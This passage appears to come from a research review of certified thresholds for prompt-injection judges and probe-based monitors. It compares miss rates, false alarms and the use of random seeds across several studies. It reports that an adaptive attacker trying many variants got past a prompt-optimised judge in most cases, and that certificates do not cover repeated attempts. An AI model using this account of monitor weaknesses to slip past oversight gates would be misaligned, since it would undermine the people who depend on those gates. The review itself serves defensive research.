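Jawad and colleagues repeated the experiment on 50 random splits of BIPIA with an older judge, because one split can't show that a guarantee holds 90% of the time. With a miss-rate target of 20%, the method certified a judge in 49 splits, and all 49 stayed within the target. At 30%, it certified a judge in all 50, and all 50 stayed within the target. The average miss rates were 9% and 15%, about half the targets. The method is therefore conservative, which leads the judge to block more harmless inputs.

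Jawad and colleagues also let an attacker try up to 100 variants of each of 30 attacks. The judge certified at 10% missed at most two of the 30, while a judge with instructions from an ordinary prompt optimizer missed 80% within 40 tries. But the certified judge allowed only 58% of harmless inputs in the main test. Its low miss rate is encouraging, but the certificate doesn't cover repeated attempts, a new mix of attacks or a change of judge model. All the calibration and test cases came from random splits of the same datasets.

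### What the random seeds were for

None of these gates used disagreement among seeds to decide a case. Where researchers did vary a seed, they had other reasons:

| Study | What the threshold or certificate limits | Calibration and test data | Use of random seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao | False alarms | Same benchmark, different cases | Ten sampled attempts by the agent for each AgentDojo case |
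| Schirmer and colleagues | False alarms or misses | Same dataset | Ten runs, to report the range of results |
| Podolinsky and colleagues | False alarms and late or missed alarms | Familiar tasks, then new ones | No part in the alarm, which uses one probe's score |
| Pona and colleagues | Reviews or overall error | Random halves of the same test sets | Three trained copies of each probe, averaged for reporting |
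| Ashok and May | Errors among decided cases, without a statistical test | Same dataset, then other datasets | None described |
| Jawad and colleagues | Misses | Random splits of the same dataset | Different splits of the data |

Averaging over seeds shows how well a method typically works, but not which of its verdicts to trust. Pona and colleagues tested an uncertainty rule that measured how far one probe's score was from the median, so its failure on the tire conversation isn't direct evidence about seed disagreement. The probe was a logistic regression on averaged activations. If it was fully trained with an L2 penalty, probes trained from other seeds would have made the same mistake with the same confidence.

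Pona and colleagues' attention-pooled probes could disagree more across seeds. Over three seeds, accuracy averaged 72.8% with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. When the weak reviewer checked the clinical notes that the gate escalated, review improved results on average for two seeds and worsened them for the third. Pona and colleagues did not report whether the three probes disagreed more often on the cases they got wrong.
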